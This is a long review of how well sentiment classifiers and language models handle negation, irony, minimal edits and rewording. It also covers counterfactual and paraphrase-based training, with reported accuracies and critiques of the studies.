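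The researchers expected a system that truly understands language to do no better than chance on shuffled sentences. That seems too strict, because a reader forced to choose would call "'s thrilling film are performances the" praise. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) reports that models tolerate scrambled text when word order adds little to what the words already reveal, and that shuffling sentences in SST-2 almost never changes the models' predictions.

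Shuffling therefore shows that SST-2 seldom requires word order, but not whether a model would use the order where it matters. In a further experiment in *Out of Order* that fits this reading, the researchers trained RoBERTa to recognise sentences with two words swapped, and then on SST-2. Its accuracy on shuffled sentences fell from 84.3% to 77.0%, so it had become more sensitive to order, but its accuracy on normal sentences did not improve (94.5% before, 94.2% after).

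### Edits designed to break a classifier

A better test uses sentences whose meaning is clear but can't be inferred from their opinion words alone. In the 2017 Build It Break It contest, some teams built sentiment classifiers and others tried to break them by editing sentences from film reviews. An original sentence and its edited version "broke" a classifier if the classifier labelled exactly one of the two correctly. Mahler, Cheung and colleagues describe 99 such pairs in *Breaking NLP*, which broke the six competing classifiers at an average rate of 72.6%.

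| Change | Original | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| negation removed | "has not quite brought it off" | "has quite brought it off" |
| "too" and "enough" | "just too dumb to make the grade" | "just dumb enough to make the grade" |
| comparison | "made me laugh harder than any movie" | "made me laugh less than any movie" |
| scare quotes | "Russell is terrific" | "Russell is 'terrific'" |
| faint praise | "I think it's a sweet film" | "I think it's a film" |

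The team submitted two pairs with scare quotes, and both broke all six classifiers.

The 72.6% break rate is worse than chance, since a classifier that guessed at random would break on half the pairs. The program that always answers "positive" would break on all 87 pairs that reversed the sentiment and on none of the 12 that kept it, a rate of 88%. On these sentences, the competing systems behaved more like that program than like random guessing. For each of the 12 pairs that kept the sentiment, at least half of the classifiers did not break. Mahler and colleagues suspect that these edits left enough of the original opinion words in place.

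*Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (Staliūnaitė and Bonfil, 2017) tested classifiers on the sentence "Munich is hardly more measured and classy than Spielberg's action-adventures". Most classifiers correctly labelled the version without "hardly" positive, but only about half labelled the version with it negative. Nearly all correctly labelled a sentence praising a "gorgeous and well-acted adaptation" positive, but they failed to label it negative when it said that the film "could have been" one.

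The teams wrote these sentences to fool machines, so the break rate doesn't estimate how often the classifiers failed on real reviews. Mahler and colleagues also had no way to check how natural their edits sounded, and they found it hard to produce even 100 pairs from the 521 sentences provided.

### Sentences that every model missed

Barnes and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for hard sentences that nobody had edited. They ran four models (a word counter, two older neural networks and BERT) on the test sets of their six datasets and collected the 1,113 sentences that all four got wrong. About a quarter of these (277) had incorrect labels. The other 836 made up 11.7% of the test data.

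The researchers noted what might have made each sentence difficult, often more than one thing. They noted mixed opinions in 185 sentences, negation in 97, comparisons in 68, irony in 58, and shifters, such as "miss" in "we miss the quirky amazement", in 50. Many other difficulties had little to do with a conflict between words and meaning, such as unusual spelling or hashtags in 180 sentences and idioms in 132.

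Barnes and colleagues infer from their analysis of negation that the models had learned to ignore most negations. Ignoring the negation gives the right answer for "I had never heard of the director, but the film is wonderful" and the wrong one for "The film is not wonderful". In the sentences they examined, the negation did not apply to the opinion in 80% of those classified correctly, compared with 25% of those misclassified. The distance between the negation and the opinion word hardly mattered, averaging 2.5 words in correctly classified sentences and 2.7 in misclassified ones.

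More detailed labels helped with some of these sentences. A model can learn from the phrase labels in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that "good" is positive and "not good" is negative. Barnes and colleagues trained one BERT model on the treebank's 8,544 sentences and another on 155,019 phrases, then compared them on the hard sentences.

| Hard sentences | Trained on sentences | Trained on phrases |
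|---|---|---|
| all | 23.0% | 31.1% |
| with negation | 23.9% | 38.6% |
| with amplifiers ("incredibly") | 13.9% | 31.9% |
| mixed opinions | 21.2% | 26.5% |
| comparisons | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| irony | 20.8% | 18.8% |
| with shifters | 33.3% | 24.4% |

Part of the overall gain comes from how the researchers chose the sentences. Of the 836 sentences, 361 came from the treebank and were chosen because the first model misclassified them, so it scored zero on those by definition. Any second model would probably have got a few of them right. This doesn't easily explain why sentences with negation gained so much more than comparisons, so the phrase labels probably did teach BERT something about "not". The losses on irony and shifters mean little, because they amount to about one and four sentences respectively.

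Negation remained a problem for encoders several years later. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) used a language model to generate test sentences for two encoders, including a large RoBERTa model trained on many sentiment datasets. Both were at least 91% accurate on SST-2, yet negation caused consistent failures.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses contrast sets, which are small groups of texts that closely resemble one test item but mostly have a different correct label. Three researchers made minimal edits by hand to 488 IMDb test reviews so that each expressed the opposite opinion and still made sense. Editing these and another 100 reviews for development took about 70 hours, or seven minutes per review. The researchers did not look for edits that would fool a classifier, because they wanted to test performance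 on the task rather than one model's weaknesses.

| | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% |
| people (a sample of at least 100 reviews) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The human scores rule out the possibility that the edited reviews were simply confusing. BERT labelled both versions correctly for 77.8% of the reviews. Given its accuracies on the two versions, the lowest possible share is $93.8 + 84.2 - 100 = 78.0\%$, which matches the reported figure to within about one review. BERT therefore almost never got both versions wrong. It failed on about 22% of the reviews, nearly always by giving both versions the same label.

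It is less clear what BERT had missed. In one example, a viewer who was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end" becomes one who was "extremely amused" and felt "quite happy". In another, the "greatest" film of 2002 becomes the "most horrendous". Edits like these replace the opinion words themselves, so even a word counter could follow many of them. BERT's mistakes may come mostly from reviews in which the untouched text still points to the old label. The 84.2% is thus a fair measure of sensitivity to meaning in long reviews, but it reveals little about negation or irony. A high score wouldn't settle the matter either. As Gardner and colleagues point out, a contrast set can reveal that a model goes wrong near a test item but can't confirm that it is right everywhere around it. (Other researchers have used edited reviews as training data.)

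### Prompted language models

Sun and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-3, and blamed its weak results partly on negation, concession and irony. They brought its accuracy on SST-2 to 97.4% by having it list clues and by giving it well-chosen examples from the training data. In their illustration, a reviewer calls a screenplay "so clever you want to hate it". The list of clues includes "want to hate it", but the remark is treated as a paradox in the reasoning, and the review is classified as positive.

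The larger GPT-4 models also classified minimally edited texts accurately. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) reversed the sentiment of informal messages, some of which mix Swahili with English. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4-32k reached F1 scores of up to 0.98 on the edited messages, while smaller models such as Mistral-7B often produced fluent but wrong explanations. As in the IMDb contrast set, though, most edits changed opinion words, tone or emoji.

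In *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to label the sentiment of 500 French and 500 Japanese Amazon reviews, half of them positive. They compared the results with those of mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder trained on natural language inference instead of sentiment.

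| Model | French, positive | French, negative | Japanese, positive | Japanese, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 92.0% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.6% | 99.2% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 99.2% | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.4% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 96.8% |

mDeBERTa misclassified 39 negative Japanese reviews as positive. Nearly all of them expressed the complaint indirectly or mixed it with praise, as in "The design is good, but...". The language models labelled 82% to 85% of these reviews correctly. This comparison is somewhat biased in their favour because it uses only reviews that mDeBERTa got wrong, and an encoder trained on sentiment might have done better. Still, a model that only weighed favourable words against unfavourable ones would probably have missed most of these complaints.

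In French, the language models mostly made the opposite error. Each labelled between 14 and 21 positive reviews as negative, but only 2 negative ones as positive. Between 67% and 79% of the reviews wrongly labelled negative contained words such as "mais" (but), "problème" (problem) or "malheureusement" (unfortunately), typically because a satisfied customer had mentioned a fault. Rajiv and colleagues conclude that the models give explicit negative words too much weight. They may be right, but they don't report how often the same words appear in reviews the models labelled correctly. Also, the correct labels came from star ratings, and a reader could reasonably see a four-star review that mostly describes a fault as negative.

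Mixed opinions are the main remaining difficulty in English as well. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová et al., 2026) compared models' labels for film reviews with reference labels. Agreement ranged from 92.25% for GPT-5.4-mini to 95.25% for GLM-5.1, and most disagreements concerned items such as "light, cute and forgettable", which two careful people could label differently. For 98% of the reviews in each language of the French and Japanese study, at least one of the four models was right. The remaining 2% is about as large as the share of doubtful labels in IMDb, so little further improvement on ordinary reviews could be measured with the labels.

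The published results on irony are harder to interpret. Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentiment classification and irony detection in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*. With the best prompts, the models' F1 scores were 0.93 and 0.95 respectively for sentiment on SST-2, but only 0.76 and 0.60 for irony detection in tweets. With a simple prompt, Gemini classified almost every tweet as ironic. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved its score considerably but slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's. In one case, GPT-4o-mini gave the right answer without reasoning, but when it was asked to reason, its output said that a sincere "kind of amazing" about a basketball trade could be ironic.

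*SarcasmReasoner* (2026) reports a similar weakness in open models that process text and other media. Without special training, the best of them reached F1 scores of 63% and 65% on two sarcasm datasets, compared with 70% and 74% for conventional models trained for the task.

These scores don't carry over directly to sentiment, because a classifier can label "I just love waiting two hours for cold soup" as negative based on the wait and the soup, without identifying the irony. The models in both studies are also either small or well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do much better.

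### Is negation solved?

In reviews, plain negation is probably no longer a practical problem for the leading language models, although neither of the 2026 sentiment studies counted negated sentences separately. Outside sentiment classification, negation still causes many errors. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) negated questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the remaining cases, they repeated the original answer, such as "Madrid".

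The model repeated its original answer more often when it had been confident in that answer. Yoon and colleagues traced the computation inside several open models and found that a negation weakens the retrieval of the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". If the original answer has very strong support, this isn't enough to displace it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly found that open models complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", but typically prefer that answer less strongly than they do without the negation. Disabling some attention components largely restores the correct preference, so the negation does affect the models, but a shortcut learned in pretraining outweighs it.

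Negation is easier to handle in sentiment classification than in factual questions, for two reasons. People often write "not good" but rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model is trained on many examples of what "not good" means. And with two labels, weakening "positive" automatically strengthens "negative", so the model doesn't have to find an alternative answer. The same mechanism could still cause mistakes when a single negation has to outweigh a lot of praise, as in "I can't agree that this is a brilliant, moving and beautifully acted film".

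The form of a negation can matter too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found very different accuracy depending on whether the same negation appeared as a prefix or as the word "not". If this also holds for sentiment, a classifier could fail to recognize that "unconvincing" and "not convincing" mean much the same thing, and treat them differently because of their wording.

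### Are such texts too rare to matter?

One can object that few customers write sentences like those in Build It Break It, so a classifier that fails on them may still work well in practice. The evidence partly supports this. Classifiers that only count words label more than 90% of long reviews correctly, and most SST-2 labels stay the same when the words are shuffled. Neither result would be possible if words and meaning often conflicted.

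But rarity also limits what a high score can show. Let $q$ be the share of texts whose words and meaning conflict, and let $A_o$ and $A_c$ be the accuracies on ordinary and conflicting texts. The overall accuracy is

$$A = (1-q)A_o + qA_c$$

Suppose 5% of texts are conflicting ($q$) and a classifier gets 97% of the others right ($A_o$). If it gets every conflicting text wrong, its overall accuracy is 92.2%, and if it does as well on them as on the others, its accuracy is 97%. Both scores would look good on a benchmark, so a high score doesn't show that a classifier understands negation or irony. Failing on contrived sentences doesn't prove that a classifier only matches words either, particularly if nobody measured how well people do on them.

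Whether these failures matter depends on how the classifier is used. A company that tracks its average rating from month to month can tolerate some misread irony, as long as its customers don't start using more of it. But Barnes and colleagues found irony mainly in negative sentences, so a classifier that takes irony literally makes customers look more satisfied than they are.

How common such texts are also depends on who writes them. mDeBERTa recognised 92.4% of the negative reviews in French but only 84.4% of those in Japanese, in which writers often begin a complaint with praise out of courtesy.

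## Performance on new kinds of text and training that reduces reliance on wording

A classifier that relies on surface cues can be accurate on text like its training data but fail on other text. For example, the word "horror" tends to appear in film reviews with low ratings. A classifier that learns this is slightly more accurate on similar reviews, but it would be less accurate on reviews from a website for horror fans, where the word might signal high ratings.

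How much it loses depends on how often the cue decides the label. Suppose the rest of the text leaves the classifier undecided for a share $q$ of reviews, so that it follows the cue. If the cue is right for a share $c_{\text{old}}$ of these in the training domain and $c_{\text{new}}$ in the new one, accuracy falls by

$$q\,(c_{\text{old}} - c_{\text{new}})$$

If $q$ is 10% and a cue's accuracy drops from 80% to 40%, the classifier's overall accuracy drops by 4 percentage points. If the cue never occurs in the new domain, the classifier has to guess on those reviews, and its overall accuracy drops by 3 points.

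Many cues keep the same relation to the label when the kind of text changes. "Terrible" is a criticism whether the review is about a film, a hotel or a toaster. But even a word that expresses an opinion can cause errors in a new domain. "Unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a serious complaint about a car's steering. A classifier's reliance on a director's name, which expresses no opinion, does little harm in car reviews because they hardly ever mention one.

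Accuracy falls on some kinds of new text, but not always on the kinds one would expect from this argument. In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 1,707 IMDb reviews. The model was 94.1% accurate on other IMDb reviews, 94.9% on Yelp and 95.2% on reviews of food products, so the change of subject did not reduce accuracy. It was only 73.0% accurate on tweets and 79.4% on SST-2, although SST-2 sentences are also about films. SST-2 isn't that hard in itself, since a RoBERTa model trained on it can exceed 94%. The difference in length and style between full reviews and single sentences seems to matter more here than cues tied to a subject.

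A fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier relied on surface cues. A better test is to remove the correlation between cue and label from the training data and see whether accuracy on new text rises.

### Reviews edited to reverse their sentiment

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDb reviews with minimal edits that kept the text coherent. The workers might change "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", put quotation marks around a word to suggest sarcasm, or insert "predictable" before "landscape". Revising a review took about five minutes. The researchers rejected roughly 2% of the revised reviews and kept one revision for each original, which gave 1,707 pairs of original and revised reviews for training, 245 for tuning and 488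 for testing.

They trained five models. The support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes use weighted word counts. The Bi-LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads the words in order, and the ELMo model is a similar network that starts from pretrained word representations. The fifth model is BERT. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on original test reviews, followed by the percentage accuracy on edited ones.

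| Training reviews | SVM | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 74.9 / 47.3 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 81.9 / 66.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 / 91.2 | 50.9 / 88.7 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 63.8 / 82.0 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 1,700 original and their edited versions | 83.7 / 87.3 | 86.1 / 91.2 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 85.0 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 82.4 / 48.2 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 82.4 / 61.1 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
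| 19,000 original | 87.8 / 60.9 | 84.3 / 42.8 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 86.5 / 64.3 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 87.8 / 76.2 | 85.2 / 48.4 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 88.3 / 84.6 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

After training on 1,700 original reviews, the word counters did no better than chance on edited ones, and training on 19,000 original reviews hardly helped. BERT was much more accurate on edited reviews, even when trained on only 1,700 originals. Training on pairs of original and edited reviews raised every model's accuracy on edited reviews to at least 87%. With 3,400 training reviews, BERT was only 1.7 points less accurate on original reviews when half of the training reviews were edited than when all were original.

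The models probably scored high on edited reviews partly because of the editors' habits. An SVM trained on 1,700 edited reviews was 91.2% accurate on other edited reviews, while one trained on 19,000 originals was only 87.8% accurate on other originals. The editors seem to have reversed many reviews with obvious words, since the words they inserted most often to make a review positive were "great", "good" and "best". BERT could also learn to tell edited reviews from original ones with 77.3% accuracy. To find out whether the models had learned something more general, the researchers had to test them on text that nobody had edited.

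### Why pairs weaken irrelevant cues

Suppose "horror" occurs in 100 training reviews, of which 80 are negative and 20 positive. The workers reverse the sentiment of all 100 but keep the word, since they have no reason to remove it. The edited versions add 80 positive and 20 negative reviews with "horror", so the word now occurs in 100 reviews of each kind and no longer predicts the label. The same happens to any word that the workers always keep.

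The word counters' weights changed as this explanation predicts. When trained on only the original or only the edited reviews, the SVM relied heavily on words like "romantic", "life" and "will" for the positive label and "horror", "script" and "minutes" for the negative one. These words lost their predictive value when Kaushik and colleagues combined the two sets.

The effect is much weaker if only a few reviews have edited versions. With 19,000 originals and 1,700 edits, the share of reviews containing "horror" that are negative would fall only from 80% to about 75%. This may be why the SVM reached 76.2% on edited reviews with that training set, compared with 87.3% when every original in the training set had an edited version.

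In another experiment, the researchers deleted the passages the workers had changed and trained the models on what was left. The remaining text fits either opinion, so a model trained on it can beat chance only by using cues unrelated to the opinion. When tested on complete original reviews, the SVM, naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM were 58% to 60% accurate, while ELMo and BERT were no better than chance. These irrelevant cues exist but are weak, and BERT did not learn them from 1,700 reviews.

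### Results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp

The table compares models trained on 3,400 original reviews with models trained on 1,700 pairs. The first figure in each cell is for the original reviews and the second is for the pairs.

| Model | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7% → 77.1% | 61.2% → 66.5% | 81.8% → 87.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 66.9% → 82.6% | 64.6% → 73.9% | 77.5% → 89.6% |
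| Bi-LSTM | 65.9% → 82.7% | 55.3% → 68.7% | 78.0% → 86.2% |
| ELMo | 79.1% → 78.4% | 69.5% → 70.0% | 82.0% → 87.2% |
| BERT | 80.0% → 85.1% | 79.3% → 82.9% | 85.3% → 89.4% |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, which is good evidence that cues from film reviews had been lowering it. But comparing equal numbers of reviews favours the edits, because each edited review takes five minutes of work, while IMDb reviews already come with ratings and take almost no work to collect. Kaushik and colleagues don't report whether training on 1,700 pairs gives higher accuracy on a new domain than training on 19,000 ordinary reviews, which a company would want to know.

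Ordinary training on pairs also ignores which reviews belong together. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, used this information. Let $x_-$ and $x_+$ be the vectors for the negative and positive versions of a review, and let $g$ be the direction in which a small change to the vector raises the classifier's positive score fastest. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

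$$1 - \cos(g,\; x_+ - x_-)$$

The penalty is zero when the classifier responds most strongly to the exact change the editor made. With a simple network, adding edited reviews raised accuracy from 78.6% to 80.8% on Amazon, from 61.0% to 63.1% on Twitter and from 82.8% to 87.4% on Yelp. Adding the penalty raised accuracy further, to 81.6%, 65.4% and 88.8% respectively. When the researchers paired reviews at random, accuracy on edited and original IMDb reviews fell to chance, so the gain depends on the correct pairing. They did not try the method on a pretrained encoder such as BERT.

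Later studies added the same human edits to the training data of stronger encoders. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used RoBERTa-base and split the reviews into sentences. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) used DeBERTa, a newer encoder, and the full IMDb training set. Bae and colleagues used RoBERTa-large. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

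| Encoder | Yelp | Product reviews | Tweets | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.1 | +5.1 | +3.6 | not tested |
| RoBERTa-base | −0.2 | +1.5 | +2.4 | +0.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | −2.7 | −1.0 | +7.6 | +9.2 |
| DeBERTa | +1.3 | not tested | +0.5 | +3.6 |

Both training sets are the same size in the first two rows, but in the other two the edits were added to the original reviews, so some of the gain could come from having more data. Human edits helped on tweets and single sentences in every test, but their benefit on full-length reviews nearly disappeared with the stronger encoders. Those encoders were already 90% to 95% accurate on Yelp without the edits, which left little room for improvement.

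These studies found that training on minimal edits can improve a classifier's accuracy on new domains and make it more sensitive to changes in meaning. None of them measured how often rewording a text changes the label the classifier gives it, so it is unknown whether this training also makes the classifier more consistent under rewording. It might even make the classifier less consistent, because it teaches the classifier that small changes in wording matter.

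### How edits can teach a model to ignore useful words

Joshi and He (2021) point out in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that training on the pairs makes a model rely less on every word the workers leave unchanged, including useful ones. If workers always reverse a review's sentiment by changing its adjectives, a sentence like "I'd see it again" occurs equally often with both labels, and the model learns to ignore it.

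They illustrate this with a linear model. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let each feature of a text equal $m_k y$ plus random noise with variance 1, where $m_k$ is the strength of the feature. A model that predicts $y$ from a weighted sum of the features, fitted by least squares, gives feature $k$ the weight

$$w_k = \frac{m_k}{1+\sum_j m_j^2}$$

Suppose there are three features: adjectives with strength 0.6, recommendations with strength 0.8 and genre words with strength 1. Editing only the adjectives removes the other two features' correlation with the label, so both get a weight of zero. The last column shows the average squared difference from the ideal model's predictions in a new domain where genre is unrelated to the label.

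| Training data | Adjectives | Recommendations | Genre words | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original texts only | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| adjectives and recommendations edited | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| only adjectives edited | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

Incomplete editing is worse than no editing in this example, even though it removes the reliance on genre. If the strengths of adjectives and recommendations were swapped, the error would be 0.11, and incomplete editing would help. When the squared strengths of the useful features add up to 1, as they do here, incomplete editing does harm if the edited features contribute less than half of that sum. (Joshi and He give the threshold as 0.767, but solving the model as they describe it gives 0.5.)

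Their experiments tested RoBERTa on natural language inference and yes/no questions about a passage, not sentiment. For inference, they sorted human edits by type, trained the model on 700 ordinary examples plus 700 edits of one type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. Training on insertions raised accuracy on new insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%. But it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 67.8% on edits that replaced single words, and from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits involving negation.

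This harm does not always occur. In the question-answering experiment, training on replaced words improved accuracy on every other type of edit too. For inference, using more types of edit with the same amount of data improved accuracy on a new dataset, as the theory predicts. The advantage of edited data over ordinary data disappeared above about 2,000 examples and depended on the encoder. On that dataset, BERT did about equally well with edited and ordinary data (60.2% and 59.7%), but RoBERTa did worse with edited data (70.0% versus 73.8%).

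The edits also strengthened a pattern in the ordinary data, where most sentence pairs with a negation were contradictions. On examples where relying on this pattern gives the wrong answer, accuracy was 49.6% with edited data and 57.5% with ordinary data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise reports that, for inference, edited data had no advantage over the same amount of ordinary data and sometimes made models less robust.

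This problem may be smaller for sentiment because a worker who reverses a long review has to change several passages, often in different ways. However, Kaushik and colleagues had two workers edit each review, and the words both changed were on average only 25.5% of the words either changed, falling to 16.2% for the longest reviews. Each worker therefore left alone many words that the other thought needed changing, and some of those words must have been useful evidence.

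### More varied edits from language models

Language models might supply more variety if the edits are too uniform. Howard and colleagues let a model rewrite sentences freely as long as the topic stayed the same. Their program identifies the phrases that name a sentence's topic, such as "plot devices". A version of GPT-2 trained only on text of the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence that must contain those phrases. In one variant, the new sentence also keeps the longest neutral opening of the original.

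The table compares this variant with human edits and with an automatic method that replaces opinion words with their opposites. Every training set contained 8,173 texts, and the figures are averages over 30 training runs.

| Edits in the training data | IMDb | Human-edited IMDb | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.2% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 77.9% | 94.7% |
| opposites | 92.7% | 94.2% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
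| freely rewritten | 92.9% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| human | 93.1% | 96.1% | 91.9% | 80.3% | 94.5% |

Free rewriting did better than replacing words with opposites on all five tests, but the gains on new domains were small, and human edits were still better for tweets. Accuracy on SST-2 also rose from 90.3% to 92.0%, but that figure deserves less weight because the GPT-2 models had been trained on SST-2, including its test sentences.

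Dixit and colleagues used real reviews to vary the edits. For each review, their program searches about eight million sentences from film and business reviews for ones that express the opposite opinion about something similar. The program extracts words from these sentences, and GPT-3 uses them to edit the review.

| Added to the full IMDb training set | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp | Human-edited IMDb |
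|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| 1,700 human edits | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| 1,700 GPT-3 edits without the search | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| 1,700 GPT-3 edits with the search | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 86.4% |

The search helped on tweets and single sentences, but not on Yelp. Yelp wasn't entirely new to the classifier, because the program took some of the words from Yelp reviews. Dixit and colleagues also added 1,700 ordinary Amazon film reviews as a control, and accuracy on SST-2 fell to 73.2%. This drop is surprisingly large for 7% more data, so the control probably makes the edits look better than they are.

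Many of the generated edits have the wrong label. Dixit and colleagues found errors in 41% of a sample, and Howard and colleagues found that only about half of the edits in the variant above changed the sentiment. A two-class model can learn almost nothing about how people express opinions from labels that are wrong half the time. The edits may help anyway because each one keeps the topic of the original and carries the opposite label. Topic words then occur equally often with both labels, whether or not the edit changed the sentiment.

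Both methods improve accuracy on new domains to some extent. Like the studies of human edits, these two did not measure consistency under rewording.

### Training on rewordings with unchanged labels

Another approach is to reword the training texts and keep their labels, which should teach a classifier not to react to wording alone.

Bae and colleagues compared the two approaches with RoBERTa-large. One training set added rewordings by a GPT model told only to rephrase the text. Another added copies with random changes, such as synonyms, deletions and swapped words.

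| Added to 1,707 IMDb reviews | Human-edited IMDb | Yelp | Food | SST-2 | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 92.3% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| random changes | 93.7% | 95.3% | 95.4% | 89.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT rewordings | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 90.2% | 78.7% |
| human edits that reverse the sentiment | 95.5% | 92.2% | 94.3% | 88.7% | 80.7% |
| Bae and colleagues' own method | 95.9% | 95.0% | 95.6% | 92.7% | 85.4% |

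On SST-2 and tweets, rewordings and random changes helped about as much as human edits. Much of the benefit of human edits on short texts may therefore come from more varied training data, not from learning what reverses an opinion. On the edited reviews, by contrast, human edits raised accuracy by 3 points, while GPT rewordings slightly lowered it.

The method in the last row combines both ideas. For each review $x$, GPT-4o-mini writes a version $x^-$ with the opposite sentiment, and a program makes a version $x^+$ by masking some words of kinds that matter little for the label, such as articles. Training then penalises the model by

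$$\max\big(0,\; d(x,x^+) - d(x,x^-) + \alpha\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the model's vectors for two texts. The penalty disappears once the masked version is closer to the original than the reversed version by at least the margin $\alpha$. In a separate test with larger training sets from IMDb, SST-2 and food reviews, the average accuracy on a dataset other than the training one was 89.6% with plain training, 89.9% with random changes and 91.6% with this method. The large gains in the table are thus partly due to the small training set.

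In *When Distributions Shifts*, Aliyu, Chibuike and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to reword tweets in Yoruba and Igbo, two Nigerian languages. They then trained a simple classifier on fixed sentence vectors of either the original tweets or an equal mix of originals and rewordings.

| Language and training data | Test set | Original tweets (validation) | Reworded tweets (validation) |
|---|---|---|---|
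| Yoruba, originals | 68.0% | 67.9% | 66.0% |
| Yoruba, mixed | 68.9% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| Igbo, originals | 72.8% | 75.9% | 64.3% |
| Igbo, mixed | 71.8% | 73.7% | 69.0% |

Mixed training narrowed the gap in accuracy between original and reworded tweets in both languages, although in Igbo this was partly because accuracy on the originals fell. Aliyu and colleagues report consistent gains in their abstract, but accuracy on the Igbo test set fell by a point. They suggest that the Igbo rewordings strayed further from the originals. If some of them changed the sentiment, the mixed training set contained wrong labels. The study is evidence that mixed training improves accuracy on reworded text, but the researchers didn't count how many rewordings changed the sentiment, and tweets reworded by a language model are not a new domain in the usual sense.

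### Training for equal predictions

Training can also reward agreement between a text $x$ and its rewording $x'$ directly. With $y$ as the correct label, the model minimises

$$-\ln P(y\mid x) + \lambda\, D\big(P(\cdot\mid x),\, P(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of agreement. The agreement term doesn't use the label, so it can also be applied to unlabelled reviews. On its own it would be useless, because a model that ignores the text satisfies it perfectly. The general idea is well established, and *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) applies it to classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of language models for safety.

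Recent experiments on related tasks give mixed results. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a test on classifying what users want from an assistant. Adding a training term for agreement between paraphrases did not improve accuracy (91.6% without it, 90.9% with it) or consistency (89.4% without it, 89.0% with it). However, the paraphrases were crude, made by swapping, deleting or repeating words.

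*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) studied robot control by written instructions. Rewording an instruction lowered the success rate by 38 points. After further training on the original instructions, the drop was still 32 points. Training on rewordings eliminated it, and adding a training term to encourage agreement between wordings made no measurable difference. If sentiment classifiers behave similarly, training on good rewordings with the right labels may be enough to prevent such a drop.

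Fine-tuning to reduce inconsistency helped a model that answers questions about medical images. Rewording the questions flipped 74% of its predictions before fine-tuning and 13% afterward, according to *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026).

The best evidence that one method can improve both consistency and accuracy comes from *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025), which trains language models on reworded prompts. The method takes the answer that more than half of the wordings produce and trains the model to give it for all of them. It also pulls the less confident predictions towards the more confident ones. Across 11 datasets, agreement between wordings rose by 11.6 points and the average F1 score by 8.9. When models were trained on one dataset and tested on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations and agreement in 64.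 Training on the majority answer alone raised F1 by 8.4 points, so pulling the predictions together added little to accuracy.

Hejabi and colleagues varied the prompt, not the text to be classified, so their results don't show how the method would perform on reworded reviews. Another weakness is that the method uses no correct labels. If a model takes an ironic complaint literally under four of five prompt wordings, the training will make it wrong under all five.
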